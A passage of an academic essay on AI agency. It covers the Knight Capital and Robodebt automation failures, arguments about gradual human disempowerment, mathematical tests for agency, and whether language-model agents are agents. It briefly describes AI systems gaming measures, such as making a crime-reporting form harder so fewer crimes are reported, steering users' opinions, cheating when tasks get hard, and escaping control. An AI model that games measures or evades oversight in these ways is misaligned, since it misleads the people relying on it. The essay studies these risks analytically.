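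In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing it was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require anyone to check the installation. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

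The router made about 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Knight was losing about $170,000 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which trading at that rate would have passed in under a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

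A simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident, as the SEC concluded, but programmers often make mistakes like this, and this one was so expensive because the router traded so fast. If it had made one trade a minute, Knight would have had about $75,000 of unwanted shares after 45 minutes. Knight also couldn't undo the trades by switching the router off, and had to get rid of the shares at a loss.

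Power Peg was a purposeful system in the sense of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's 1943 paper while it had its counter, because it compared the shares it had traded with the shares the customer wanted and stopped when they matched. It did the damage after it had lost this feedback. So the router, like Wiener's bottle factory, ruined its owner without wanting anything, and the loss of feedback that made it less like an agent also made it more dangerous.

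### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm over about four years, so speed can't explain the harm. The scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of a public inquiry's report, describes how the welfare department did this before the scheme. The department compared the income that employers reported to the tax office with the income that recipients had declared, and selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer then checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

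Under Robodebt, the department tried to remove the officer from the process. It sent people letters telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, or just confirmed the employer's figure, the program spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a whole year. If this made someone's income look too high for the payments they had received, the program raised a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty.

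But Australian law based the payments on what people actually earned each fortnight. In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns nothing while she is claiming, so she is entitled to the full benefit and owes nothing. Averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the program calculates a debt of A$5,850, and the penalty brings it to A$6,435.

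From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files it used to review in a year. By the end of January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. It could have expected to use averaging this often, because only about 40% of people had got in touch during its own trials. It had also left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Anyone who wanted to contest a debt might need payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

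Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, point out that the algorithm was simple compared with many modern ones, which made the harm "entirely predictable from the outset". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Wiener had worried about machines that do their damage before anyone understands what is happening, but in this case people had plenty of time to understand. Review counts in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show that about four fifths of the 1.15 million reviews came after the start of 2017, when the inquiry thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent.

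The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Recovering most of the money took years and a class action, and some of the other harm could not be reversed. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

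The wrong rule, the scale at which the department applied it and the lack of review all contributed to the harm. An officer who used averaging on one file might have noticed that the woman in the example had no job. The program repeated the mistake for everyone, and the people with the least money and time had to find it.

### A program that assessors cannot overrule

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and that a public body audit the systems. The government promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

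The New Daily's *So why are we making the same mistakes?* (April 2026) argued that Australia still had nothing in place to prevent a repeat. Its main example was support for older people, where a human assessor sees the person and enters information into a program that calculates a support package. The assessor cannot override the result. As an opinion piece, it is better evidence of how the system works than of how much harm the system has done.

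Still, the design shows that a person can be involved without reviewing the decision. Suppose an assessor visits a man who is able to cook but has hardly eaten since his wife died. If the program has no question about this, the assessor may know that the package is too small but be unable to change it. A successful appeal might get him more help next year, but he would already have missed meals this winter.

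There is a reasonable case for not letting assessors override a program, since a fixed formula treats similar people alike and some assessors would be more generous than others. But if assessors can't correct the formula, it is more important that someone else can. The lack of review was an oversight at Knight but is deliberate here, so an error in the formula would affect everyone it applies to until someone changed it.

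### How a society might lose control gradually

People could have stopped any of these programs. Some writers on AI risk think similar failures could eventually add up to an irreversible loss of control, even if no machine ever rebelled.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the American AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will be much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce the number of crimes people report than to reduce crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 800 of them. Better patrols would prevent 50 burglaries, which would cut reports by about 40. Making the online reporting form more annoying would prevent none, but if only 600 victims then completed it, reports would fall by 200. A system that searches for the lowest number of reports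 will therefore choose the more annoying form over better patrols.

A weak system might never find this option, so the measure would work well for a while. As systems improve, they find more ways to change the number without changing what it was supposed to measure. People can respond by using a better measure, such as a survey of victims, but a powerful enough system might learn to influence the answers. Christiano feared that companies and governments would come to run on measures like these, while people became less and less able to tell what was really going on. He did not expect there to be a clear moment when humans lost control. (The second half of his essay is about AI systems that seek influence, which is closer to Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals.)

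Robodebt looks like an early version of the problem. The government could easily estimate its expected savings, A$1.7 billion over five years, and paid much less attention to whether the debts were real. But people chose savings as the measure, and the program did no searching or learning. The case also shows that pursuing a bad measure can fail even by that measure, since Murray and colleagues report that the scheme ended up costing A$565 million.

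Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was more interested in competition. In a 2021 essay he described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which carry on in much the same way whichever agents take part, because if one drops out another takes its place. His main example was a future economy in which companies automate more and more of their management. The automated companies work faster, so they do best when they trade with one another. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as clean water and breathable air.

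Replacing the people in charge might not help. Suppose an industry has 100 firms of equal size. Ten of them automate their decisions and grow by 20% a year, while the others keep people in charge and grow by 5%. The ten firms have about 62% of the industry after 20 years and about 86% after 30, even though none of the other 90 has automated. If a more cautious boss took over one of the ten and brought back human approval, that firm would fall behind and the other nine would keep growing.

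Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the broadest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI could do most of this work more cheaply, so these institutions would need people less.
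3. People would then have less power to make the institutions serve them, even if they could still vote and own property.
4. Losses in one area would make the others worse. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them.
5. People might therefore lose almost all their influence, with no realistic way to get it back.

The best evidence for the third step comes from countries whose governments rely on oil revenue. These governments have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them than governments that depend on taxing wages, and many oil states are undemocratic. Norway is rich in oil and democratic, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. These cases suggest that oil revenue tends to make governments less responsive to their citizens, and that strong institutions can resist this tendency.

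Robodebt ended because tribunal members, journalists, lawyers and the people who received the letters had ways to fight it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this kind of pressure would stop working. Their argument is hard to test in advance because the small failures we can study happened in societies where people could still correct them.

### Are people still driving it?

A natural objection is that agents were involved in all of these harms. Companies automate because their owners want profits, and governments automate because ministers want savings. Many companies and governments are also group agents on List and Pettit's account. On this view, the danger in all these cases comes from people using tools badly, as Wiener thought in 1950.

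Robodebt supports this objection. Officials designed the scheme, and Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed to its development after a memo told him that the law would need to change. The cabinet proposal said, falsely, that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. When criticism grew, the government attacked the critics. Different ministers might well have ended the scheme in January 2017, so the process depended on who took part in it.

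Critch and Kulveit can accept that people take part at every step. They claim that these people do not choose the overall result, and that replacing any one of them would hardly change it. Overfishing works this way. Each crew wants a good catch, none of them wants the fish to disappear, and a crew that stays in port leaves more fish for the others to catch. Human agents do cause overfishing, but saying so would not help anyone work out how to stop it.

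Both sides are right about different cases, and it helps to ask whether someone else in the same position would have done the same thing. If not, the solution is to hold people accountable. If so, the solution has to change the position, for example by putting the same limits on every competitor at once. Governments overcame competitive pressure this way in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But few companies made those chemicals, and they could sell substitutes, whereas a limit on automation would affect nearly every industry.

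The law professor Terry Carney criticised Robodebt before it ended. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such harm. If he is right, even Robodebt was not caused only by a few bad decision-makers.

These larger arguments also assume more capable machines than those in the cases. For an economy to run without people, its AI systems would have to be able to plan, deal with surprises and finish long projects. Such systems might meet most of Carlsmith's and Ngo's conditions. The arguments don't require an agent only in the sense that no machine has to plan against people or have purposes of its own.

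### The argument over the word "agent"

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues argued that some harms become more likely as systems become more agentic. They left agency undefined but listed four characteristics that tend to increase it: how much the designers leave the system to work out, how directly it affects the world, how far it pursues a goal, and how far ahead it plans. They thought systems with more of these characteristics could cause harms that are delayed or spread across society and leave people collectively with less power.

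Knight's router and the Robodebt program both affected the world directly, with nobody approving each trade or debt. They had almost none of the other three characteristics, so direct impact was enough to cause serious harm. A regulator who waited for a system to score highly on all four would miss cases like these. The other characteristics probably matter more for unforeseen harms, because a system that works out its own methods can fail in ways its designers never considered.

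Some critics think that describing systems as agents is itself harmful. Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle made a critique of this kind in *Agents without Agency*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. Drawing on anthropology and sociology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property that a system has more or less of. In their view, agency depends on accountability: an agent is someone whom others can praise or blame, and who may have to give reasons for what they did. They examined six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research and found that five left out accountability completely.

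On this view, a company that calls its product an agent is preparing to blame the agent if the product fails. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which companies would avoid liability if the law came to treat AI agents as persons. They would prefer a licensing system, in which a public authority decides what a product may do and who is responsible for it. California has done this with driverless cars, and has both granted and withdrawn permission.

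Rehak (2025) similarly argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that talk of agents diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use these systems. He mentions the trading crashes of 2012 as examples of surprising behaviour with no intention behind it. That description fits Knight's router, which also shows that a system without intentions can still cause harm.

The charge about blame is unfair to Chan and colleagues, who wrote explicitly that recognising agency in algorithmic systems does not remove or shift human responsibility. It is more convincing as a warning about how other people might use the word. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, explain how the word "autonomous" can shift blame away from people. To an engineer it means that a system runs without a prompt at each step, while to a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant it means being able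 to live by principles one has thought about and accepted. When a company explains a failure by saying that its system acted autonomously, the first meaning is true, but the second suggests that the investigation can stop there, even though someone decided what the system had permission to delete.

But refusing to call a system an agent does not always identify who is responsible. Medsker and Virmani also say that the behaviour of modern AI agents comes from so many sources, including training data, design choices and live inputs, that no single person or company fully controls it. Knight owned the program, made the mistake and lost the money. But if one company trains a model, another builds a product with it and a third gives that product access to its files, each can plausibly blame the other two, whether or not anyone calls the system an agent.

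### Does denying agency make the risk smaller?

Jaeger thinks only self-producing systems are agents, so he wants public debate to concentrate on the dangers of the algorithmic tools we already have, including their power to deceive people. He calls regulation urgent, says responsibility lies with humans, and wants a clear way to tell algorithms apart from real agents. He thinks an artificial general intelligence escaping our control is not a realistic worry at present.

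The cases in this section support Jaeger's conclusion that existing tools can do great harm, even when, like Robodebt, they use simple arithmetic. They do not support his doubt that AI could run free. One of his reasons is that algorithms rely on people "to mediate their effect on the world". People connected Knight's router to the stock exchanges, but the program then made 4 million trades without anyone mediating them.

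Whether denying a system's agency should lower estimates of its risk depends on what is being denied. The claim that a system has no purposes of its own is no reason to expect fewer failures like Knight's or Robodebt's, and it doesn't answer Christiano, Critch or Kulveit, because none of their arguments assumes that the system has purposes. An inability to plan or to cope with unfamiliar situations would be a good reason to worry less about a system resisting shutdown or replacing most workers, and experiments can test for those abilities without settling whether bacteria are agents and programs are not.

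Jaeger makes both kinds of claim, and his argument about AI escaping control depends on the second. If programs turn out to handle the vague problems he expected them to fail at, his reassurance about AI escaping control would no longer hold, though his account of agency could still be correct.

In the remaining disputes, denying agency mainly changes who is held responsible for the harm, but that can still affect how much harm occurs. Suppose a safety check costs a firm $1 million a year and prevents a 1% chance of a loss like Knight's $460 million. The expected saving is $4.6 million, so a firm that would bear the whole loss should pay for the check. If the firm could pass nine tenths of the loss on to others, its expected saving would fall to $460,000, and it would be better off financially without the check.

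Knight bore most of its own loss. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the failure had already cost it. The officials behind Robodebt, by contrast, risked other people's money, and for three years they had little reason to check whether the debts were real.

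## Mathematical tests for whether a system is an agent, 2018 to 2026

Some computer scientists have tried to test for agency using mathematical definitions. Three proposals, each with authors at DeepMind, build on Dennett's idea that agents are the systems we predict well by assuming they have goals. Each proposal gives a different result for a thermostat.

### Goal-seekers and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two kinds of explanation against each other. A device explanation gives the output that follows each input. An agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what would achieve it. Each explanation assigns some probability to the behaviour that an observer recorded. The method averages these probabilities over all the agent explanations on offer to get a figure *A*, and over all the device explanations to get *D*. If both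 kinds seemed equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives:

probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

For example, if *A* is 1 in 100 and *D* is 1 in 1,000, the probability is 10/11, or about 91%.

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device explanation could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. In an agent explanation, the triangle had one balloon as its goal and usually took the shortest route there. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanations by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanations by about 940 to one. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon,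 though 36 would have been enough.

The result depends heavily on which explanations are compared. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned around and went to another. Device explanations easily beat those that treated the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal, but lost overwhelmingly to those that let the agent change goals along the way. The method also allows only two answers, device or agent, so another triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was rated 92% likely to be a device, even though no device explanation predicted its path well.

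One could consider every possible program instead of choosing the explanations by hand, and treat shorter and faster programs as more likely. But agent explanations would then have an unfair advantage, because the method does their planning without counting it against them, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything might look like an agent. They suggest a penalty to compensate, but someone has to choose its size.

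Orseau and his co-authors think the thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. One of the neural networks in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well by only reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Describing how it reacts requires a huge list of weights, so "it wants to win" is a much simpler description. Complexity therefore counts towards agency on this definition if the complicated mechanism produces behaviour with a simple goal. They add that any physical system can be described either as reacting to its inputs or as pursuing a goal, and that their probability is subjective.

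### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. They argue that a test should not look only at what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Supposing that the rock wants to stop the water would predict its behaviour perfectly, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider.

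Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If it tries to go left, it gets the cheese 30% of the time. A mouse that has learned this from many trials tries to go right.

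An ordinary causal diagram of the example has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a second layer, with a node for the rule that determines each variable: the mouse's policy, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese tends to be. An experimenter changes one rule at a time and gives the mouse time to learn about the change. If the mouse's policy changes in response, the experimenter draws an arrow to it from the changed rule. The experimenter then repeats this with some of the ordinary arrows cut.

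| Experiment | Does the mouse's policy change? |
|---|---|
| The cheese is now on the left 90% of the time | Yes, it goes left |
| The mouse now slips 75% of the time | Yes, it goes left |
| The ice changes, but the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese | No |
| The cheese moves, but the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up | No |

The mouse stops responding to the ice when its position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese, so its position was only a means to an end. It also stops responding to the cheese when its choice has no effect. The procedure therefore labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the mouse's goal, without the experimenter having to know either in advance.

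Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The finished thermostat is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent. Kenton and his co-authors say much the same about programs that learn by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the program generally isn't once its policy is frozen.

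This sounds like Samuel's view that a machine's intentions are its programmer's, but the definition allows imposed purposes. A thermostat that tried both switch settings every morning and kept whichever brought the room closer to 20 degrees would adapt to the cooler and pass the test, even though a manufacturer chose the 20 degrees. This would take only a few extra lines of code. Complexity matters much less here than it does for Orseau, since even a tiny program can be an agent if it adapts, and no program with a frozen policy is one, however large.

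Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every decision and goal correctly, given five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available policy. Another is that only decisions respond to changes the way the mouse's choice does, which is close to assuming the definition. So the theorem shows that the procedure can find ideal agents among parts that never adapt, but it can't show that everything that adapts this way is an agent.

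### A score for goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott, who worked on *Discovering Agents*, later helped to develop an alternative. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that someone could draw the mouse's situation without the second layer of the diagram, and the earlier procedure would then find no agent. They also wanted a number instead of a yes or no. Their measure is how much better than chance a goal-based model predicts a system's choices. To calculate it:

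1. Pick the choices to study and a goal that the system might have.
2. For each possible level of success at that goal, take the model that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find which of these models best predicts the system's choices.
4. Subtract the score of a model that guesses at random.

With *n* options per choice, the result for a single choice is the average of

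ln *q* − ln(1/*n*)

where *q* is the probability that the best model gave to the option the system actually took.

In the simplest case there is no ice, and the mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese a fraction *p* of the time, the best model predicts this with probability *p*, and the score is

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first two terms add up to −0.50. Adding ln 2, which is 0.69, gives a score of 0.19.

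| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A nat is a unit of information. A choice between two options can reveal at most one bit, or about 0.69 nats. Ten such choices could reveal up to 6.9 nats, so a high total may partly reflect a long task.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that neither result is likely to be an accident, and suggest that anyone who disagrees could add a minus sign to the first mouse's score. The problem is clearer with a thermostat, which also has two options and always picks the one that brings the room closer to the target. If the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, the thermostat gets the maximum score of 0.69. If someone swaps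 the heater for a cooler, it always picks the wrong option and still scores 0.69. The thermostat therefore gets the maximum score on this measure, although it fails Kenton's test and Orseau considers it borderline.

The measure also accounts for how hard the goal is. In one experiment, a program crossed a small grid to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The best possible policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four did, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

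A researcher still has to choose which goals to consider. If the goal can be any pattern in the system's own outputs, every deterministic program gets the maximum score. MacDermott and his co-authors note that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the researcher doesn't think of the system's real goal, so a low score is not evidence against goal-directedness.

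Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the problem of choosing goals is more fundamental. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, or any cheese, or anything to eat, or to stop another mouse from getting it. Further experiments could tell some of these goals apart, but there will always be finer distinctions. They conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument is a good reason not to read too much into one experiment, but people's motives raise the same difficulty. If a man poisons his rich uncle, the police may never find out whether he did it for money or revenge, but that doesn't mean he had no motive.

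Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted points into two groups and had no goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success with a language model that moved through a grid towards a target. They decoded a rough map of the model's position and the target's from its internal activity, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to judge whether a system has a goal, since a system that keeps missing a target may be trying to reach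 it and failing.

### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) claim that agency, like the speed of a train, can only be measured relative to a frame of reference. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency into four and argue that each depends on a choice the observer makes first.

An agent needs a boundary, but when a person feels their way with a stick, the stick could be part of the agent or part of its surroundings. An agent must also be the source of its actions, and Kenton and his co-authors admit that their procedure for finding such sources depends on which variables the diagram includes. An agent must have a goal, but we could say even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20. Whether an agent adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour we count.

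Floridi and Sanders had already treated agency as relative to a level of abstraction. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. They present this as a philosophical argument and have not yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their claim.

The examples better support the claim that agency depends on a frame than the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and both are facts. Some facts about motion also hold in many frames. Observers on the platform and on another train moving at a steady speed will agree that her train is braking. Similarly, some systems may count as agents in every frame that is useful for predicting them. Abel and his co-authors suggest that predictive power could be used to choose between frames.

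The stick is also a poor comparison for a cell, which makes its own boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a related objection, that approaches like Kenton's model agents from the outside, so whether a system counts as an agent may depend on the observer. The paper tries to formalise a system that determines its own behaviour. Such a system would follow large-scale laws that are independent of the laws for its parts, without breaking the laws of physics. This definition demands much more of an agent than any of the three tests does.

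*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) offers a condition that any agent would have to meet, though meeting it would not make a system an agent. The way a system transforms the information it receives must depend on its own earlier states and outputs, and must be able to change over time. An ordinary thermostat would presumably fail this test.

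### Agents made of parts

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use Kenton's approach to work out when several parts form a single agent, which bears on whether complexity can produce agency. Anything behaves perfectly if its goal gives every outcome the same value. To exclude such cases, they call something a non-trivial agent only if its policy also differs between at least two situations.

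They then prove that some combinations can't be agents. If none of the parts behind a decision would ever change its own rule in response to changes elsewhere, and if the description of the whole keeps all the information that the parts receive, then the whole is not a non-trivial agent, however many parts it has. For example, wiring together a million ordinary thermostats would not make them an agent in this sense. The theorem doesn't cover parts that learn, so it doesn't show that no program can be an agent.

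A system can also have a goal that none of its parts has. In a common kind of machine learning, one part of the system, the actor, chooses the action that another part, the critic, rates highest. The critic only tries to predict rewards accurately. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that for a single decision we can accurately describe the two together as one agent trying to get as much reward as possible, even though neither part has that goal.

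They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed what individual citizens wanted and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. When countries adopted the median vote, the prediction error was 89% lower than if the researchers had assumed that nothing would change. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the predictions were 9% worse than that assumption. List and Pettit had argued that a group's procedures help to make it an agent, and in this simulation the same citizens were easy or hard to treat as one agent depending on the voting rule.

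### What passing would prove

These methods are useful for finding out what a system is trying to influence. For example, a program that recommends content might get more clicks by nudging people towards extreme views, because such people are easier to predict. One proposed safeguard was to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a model of each user, based on their original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues asked whether the program's policy would change if people reacted differently to its recommendations, and found that it would if engineers had built the user model from past clicks, as they often do. The program could therefore still be steering people's opinions, and an engineer can act on that without deciding whether it is an agent.

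Realists about intentional states have no reason to accept a high score as proof of agency, because a lookup table that listed the right move for every situation would score the same on MacDermott's measure as a system that worked the moves out. *Active Inference* (2026) tries to get closer to the standard account of action by measuring whether states like beliefs and desires cause what a system does. Even that may not be enough, as Davidson's climber shows. His wish to be rid of the man on his rope predicts that his grip will loosen, but it loosens because the thought of dropping the man unnerves him. If loosening his grip would not have dropped the man, he would not have been unnerved and would have held on. The movement therefore depends on its consequences, much as Kenton's definition requires, but it is not an action he performed.

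Someone who thinks that agents must produce themselves can reject the tests for a different reason. The thermostat that tries both settings passes Kenton's test, although it does nothing to keep itself in existence. A bacterium that swims towards a sugar it can't digest might fail, because it doesn't change course when swimming stops bringing it food. Jaeger could say that any test with these results measures the wrong thing.

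People who think that programs can be agents don't have to accept a failure either. Suppose a new rule says that whoever gives checkmate loses. A chess program will go on giving checkmate until someone edits the rules stored in its memory, and will then search for different moves. The program adapted, and is therefore an agent, if the edit counts as telling it about the change, but not if the edit counts as redesigning it. A person would also go on giving checkmate until someone mentioned the new rule, and nobody would call that a redesign. Kenton's definition requires that the system can find out about the change, but gives no general way to distinguish informing a program from redesigning it.

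Computer scientists have not settled on a formal definition either. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (October 2026) says that an ordinary process has a program, while an agent has something that generates policies. It offers this only as a working definition and leaves open how to represent an agent's observations and what it means for the agent to achieve its goal.

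## Whether language-model agents are agents, 2022 to 2026

Engineers build a language-model agent from several parts, and philosophers who disagree about whether it is an agent often have different parts in mind. It therefore helps to understand how the system works first.

### From predicting text to doing a job

The first round of training teaches a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The trained network takes in a text and gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" 97%. A separate step then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

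A second round of training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The model learns partly by imitating good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. To train an agent, engineers may use tasks that take hundreds of steps, such as writing code, and the score may depend on whether the finished code passes its tests.

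The model still only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness does the rest. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it runs the tools and keeps the model in a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to find out why some payments fail. The harness gives the model a prompt that describes the job and the available tools. The model writes a request to search the payment records, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text. The results show that every failure happened on the 31st of a month, so the model requests the code that handles dates, changes a line and runs the tests. If the tests fail, it reads the error message and tries something else. When the text gets too long, the model writes notes to a file, and the harness starts a new text that begins with the notes.

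*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* lists four properties of such systems: they keep running and accumulate experience, work without step-by-step direction, pursue goals, and operate in open environments, where nobody has modelled in advance which facts will matter. Earlier programs had some of these properties, but a single general-purpose system now has all four.

### Which part would be the agent?

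The agent in the payments example could be the model, one run of it, the character that talks to the shop's owner, or the model, harness, tools and notes together.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a "thread", a series of processing steps tied to a single conversation, in which each step inherits the history of the conversation so far. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers rules out the model itself because it is a list of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. He also rules out any particular computer, because it handles many people's conversations at once and can transfer any of them to another machine.

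Chalmers calls these threads "quasi-agents". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief, whether or not it really does. He admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of the flat. The term can't settle the argument between Dennett and the realists, but it lets people describe a language model's behaviour without taking a side.

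Congdon doubts that threads are unified. An engineer could switch between two companies' models at every token, and Congdon expects the reply would still make sense. This is a good reason not to identify the agent with either model, but it seems a weaker reason not to identify it with the thread, because both models would be continuing the same conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion that users seem to meet is an illusion, because ten exchanges in a conversation might be processed in ten different data centres. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the companion exists in the interaction between the user and the model, each of which keeps predicting what the other will do, so it doesn't matter how many computers are involved.

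Keeling and Street compare a model's character to one in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. The Queen's dislike of bards helps to predict what happens next, but the Queen has no mind of her own, because Roberta's and Callum's minds explain the game better. For example, the Queen may suddenly forgive the bard because Roberta has a train to catch. Keeling and Street think a model's character is different, because no simpler explanation based on a player behind it works as well. They say this makes it plausible that the character has a mind if Dennett is right that useful patterns of belief are real, but they do not try to show that he is.

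Congdon points out that a model told to play a villain immediately reverses its apparent beliefs. This makes the model look more like Roberta than the Queen, although it is less clear that the model has anything like Roberta's train to catch.

For systems that do jobs, the best candidate for the agent is usually the whole assembly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, compare the model to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but is not the person. If the shop's engineers switch to a newer model halfway through the job, the new model reads the notes and carries on with the same plan. If they keep the old model but delete the notes, it has no record of the job. The goal of fixing the payments therefore belongs to the assembly, but a tendency to cheat when a task gets hard may come from the model, and would then show up in every assembly that uses it.

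### Beliefs in a text file

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct examples, does not. A program that learned to label photographs gains nothing from how one label affects the next photograph, whereas a system trained by reinforcement learns to use such effects. In the payments example, writing a new test fixes nothing, but the model can use the result to decide where to look next. A language model that has only learned to predict text would fail Butlin's condition, but one that has also learned from long tasks could meet it.

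Butlin (2023) adds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that a system can reasonably be said to act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead through possible actions. Chess programs do this by design. Most language models have no such search built in, although a model can write out several options and compare them before it acts.

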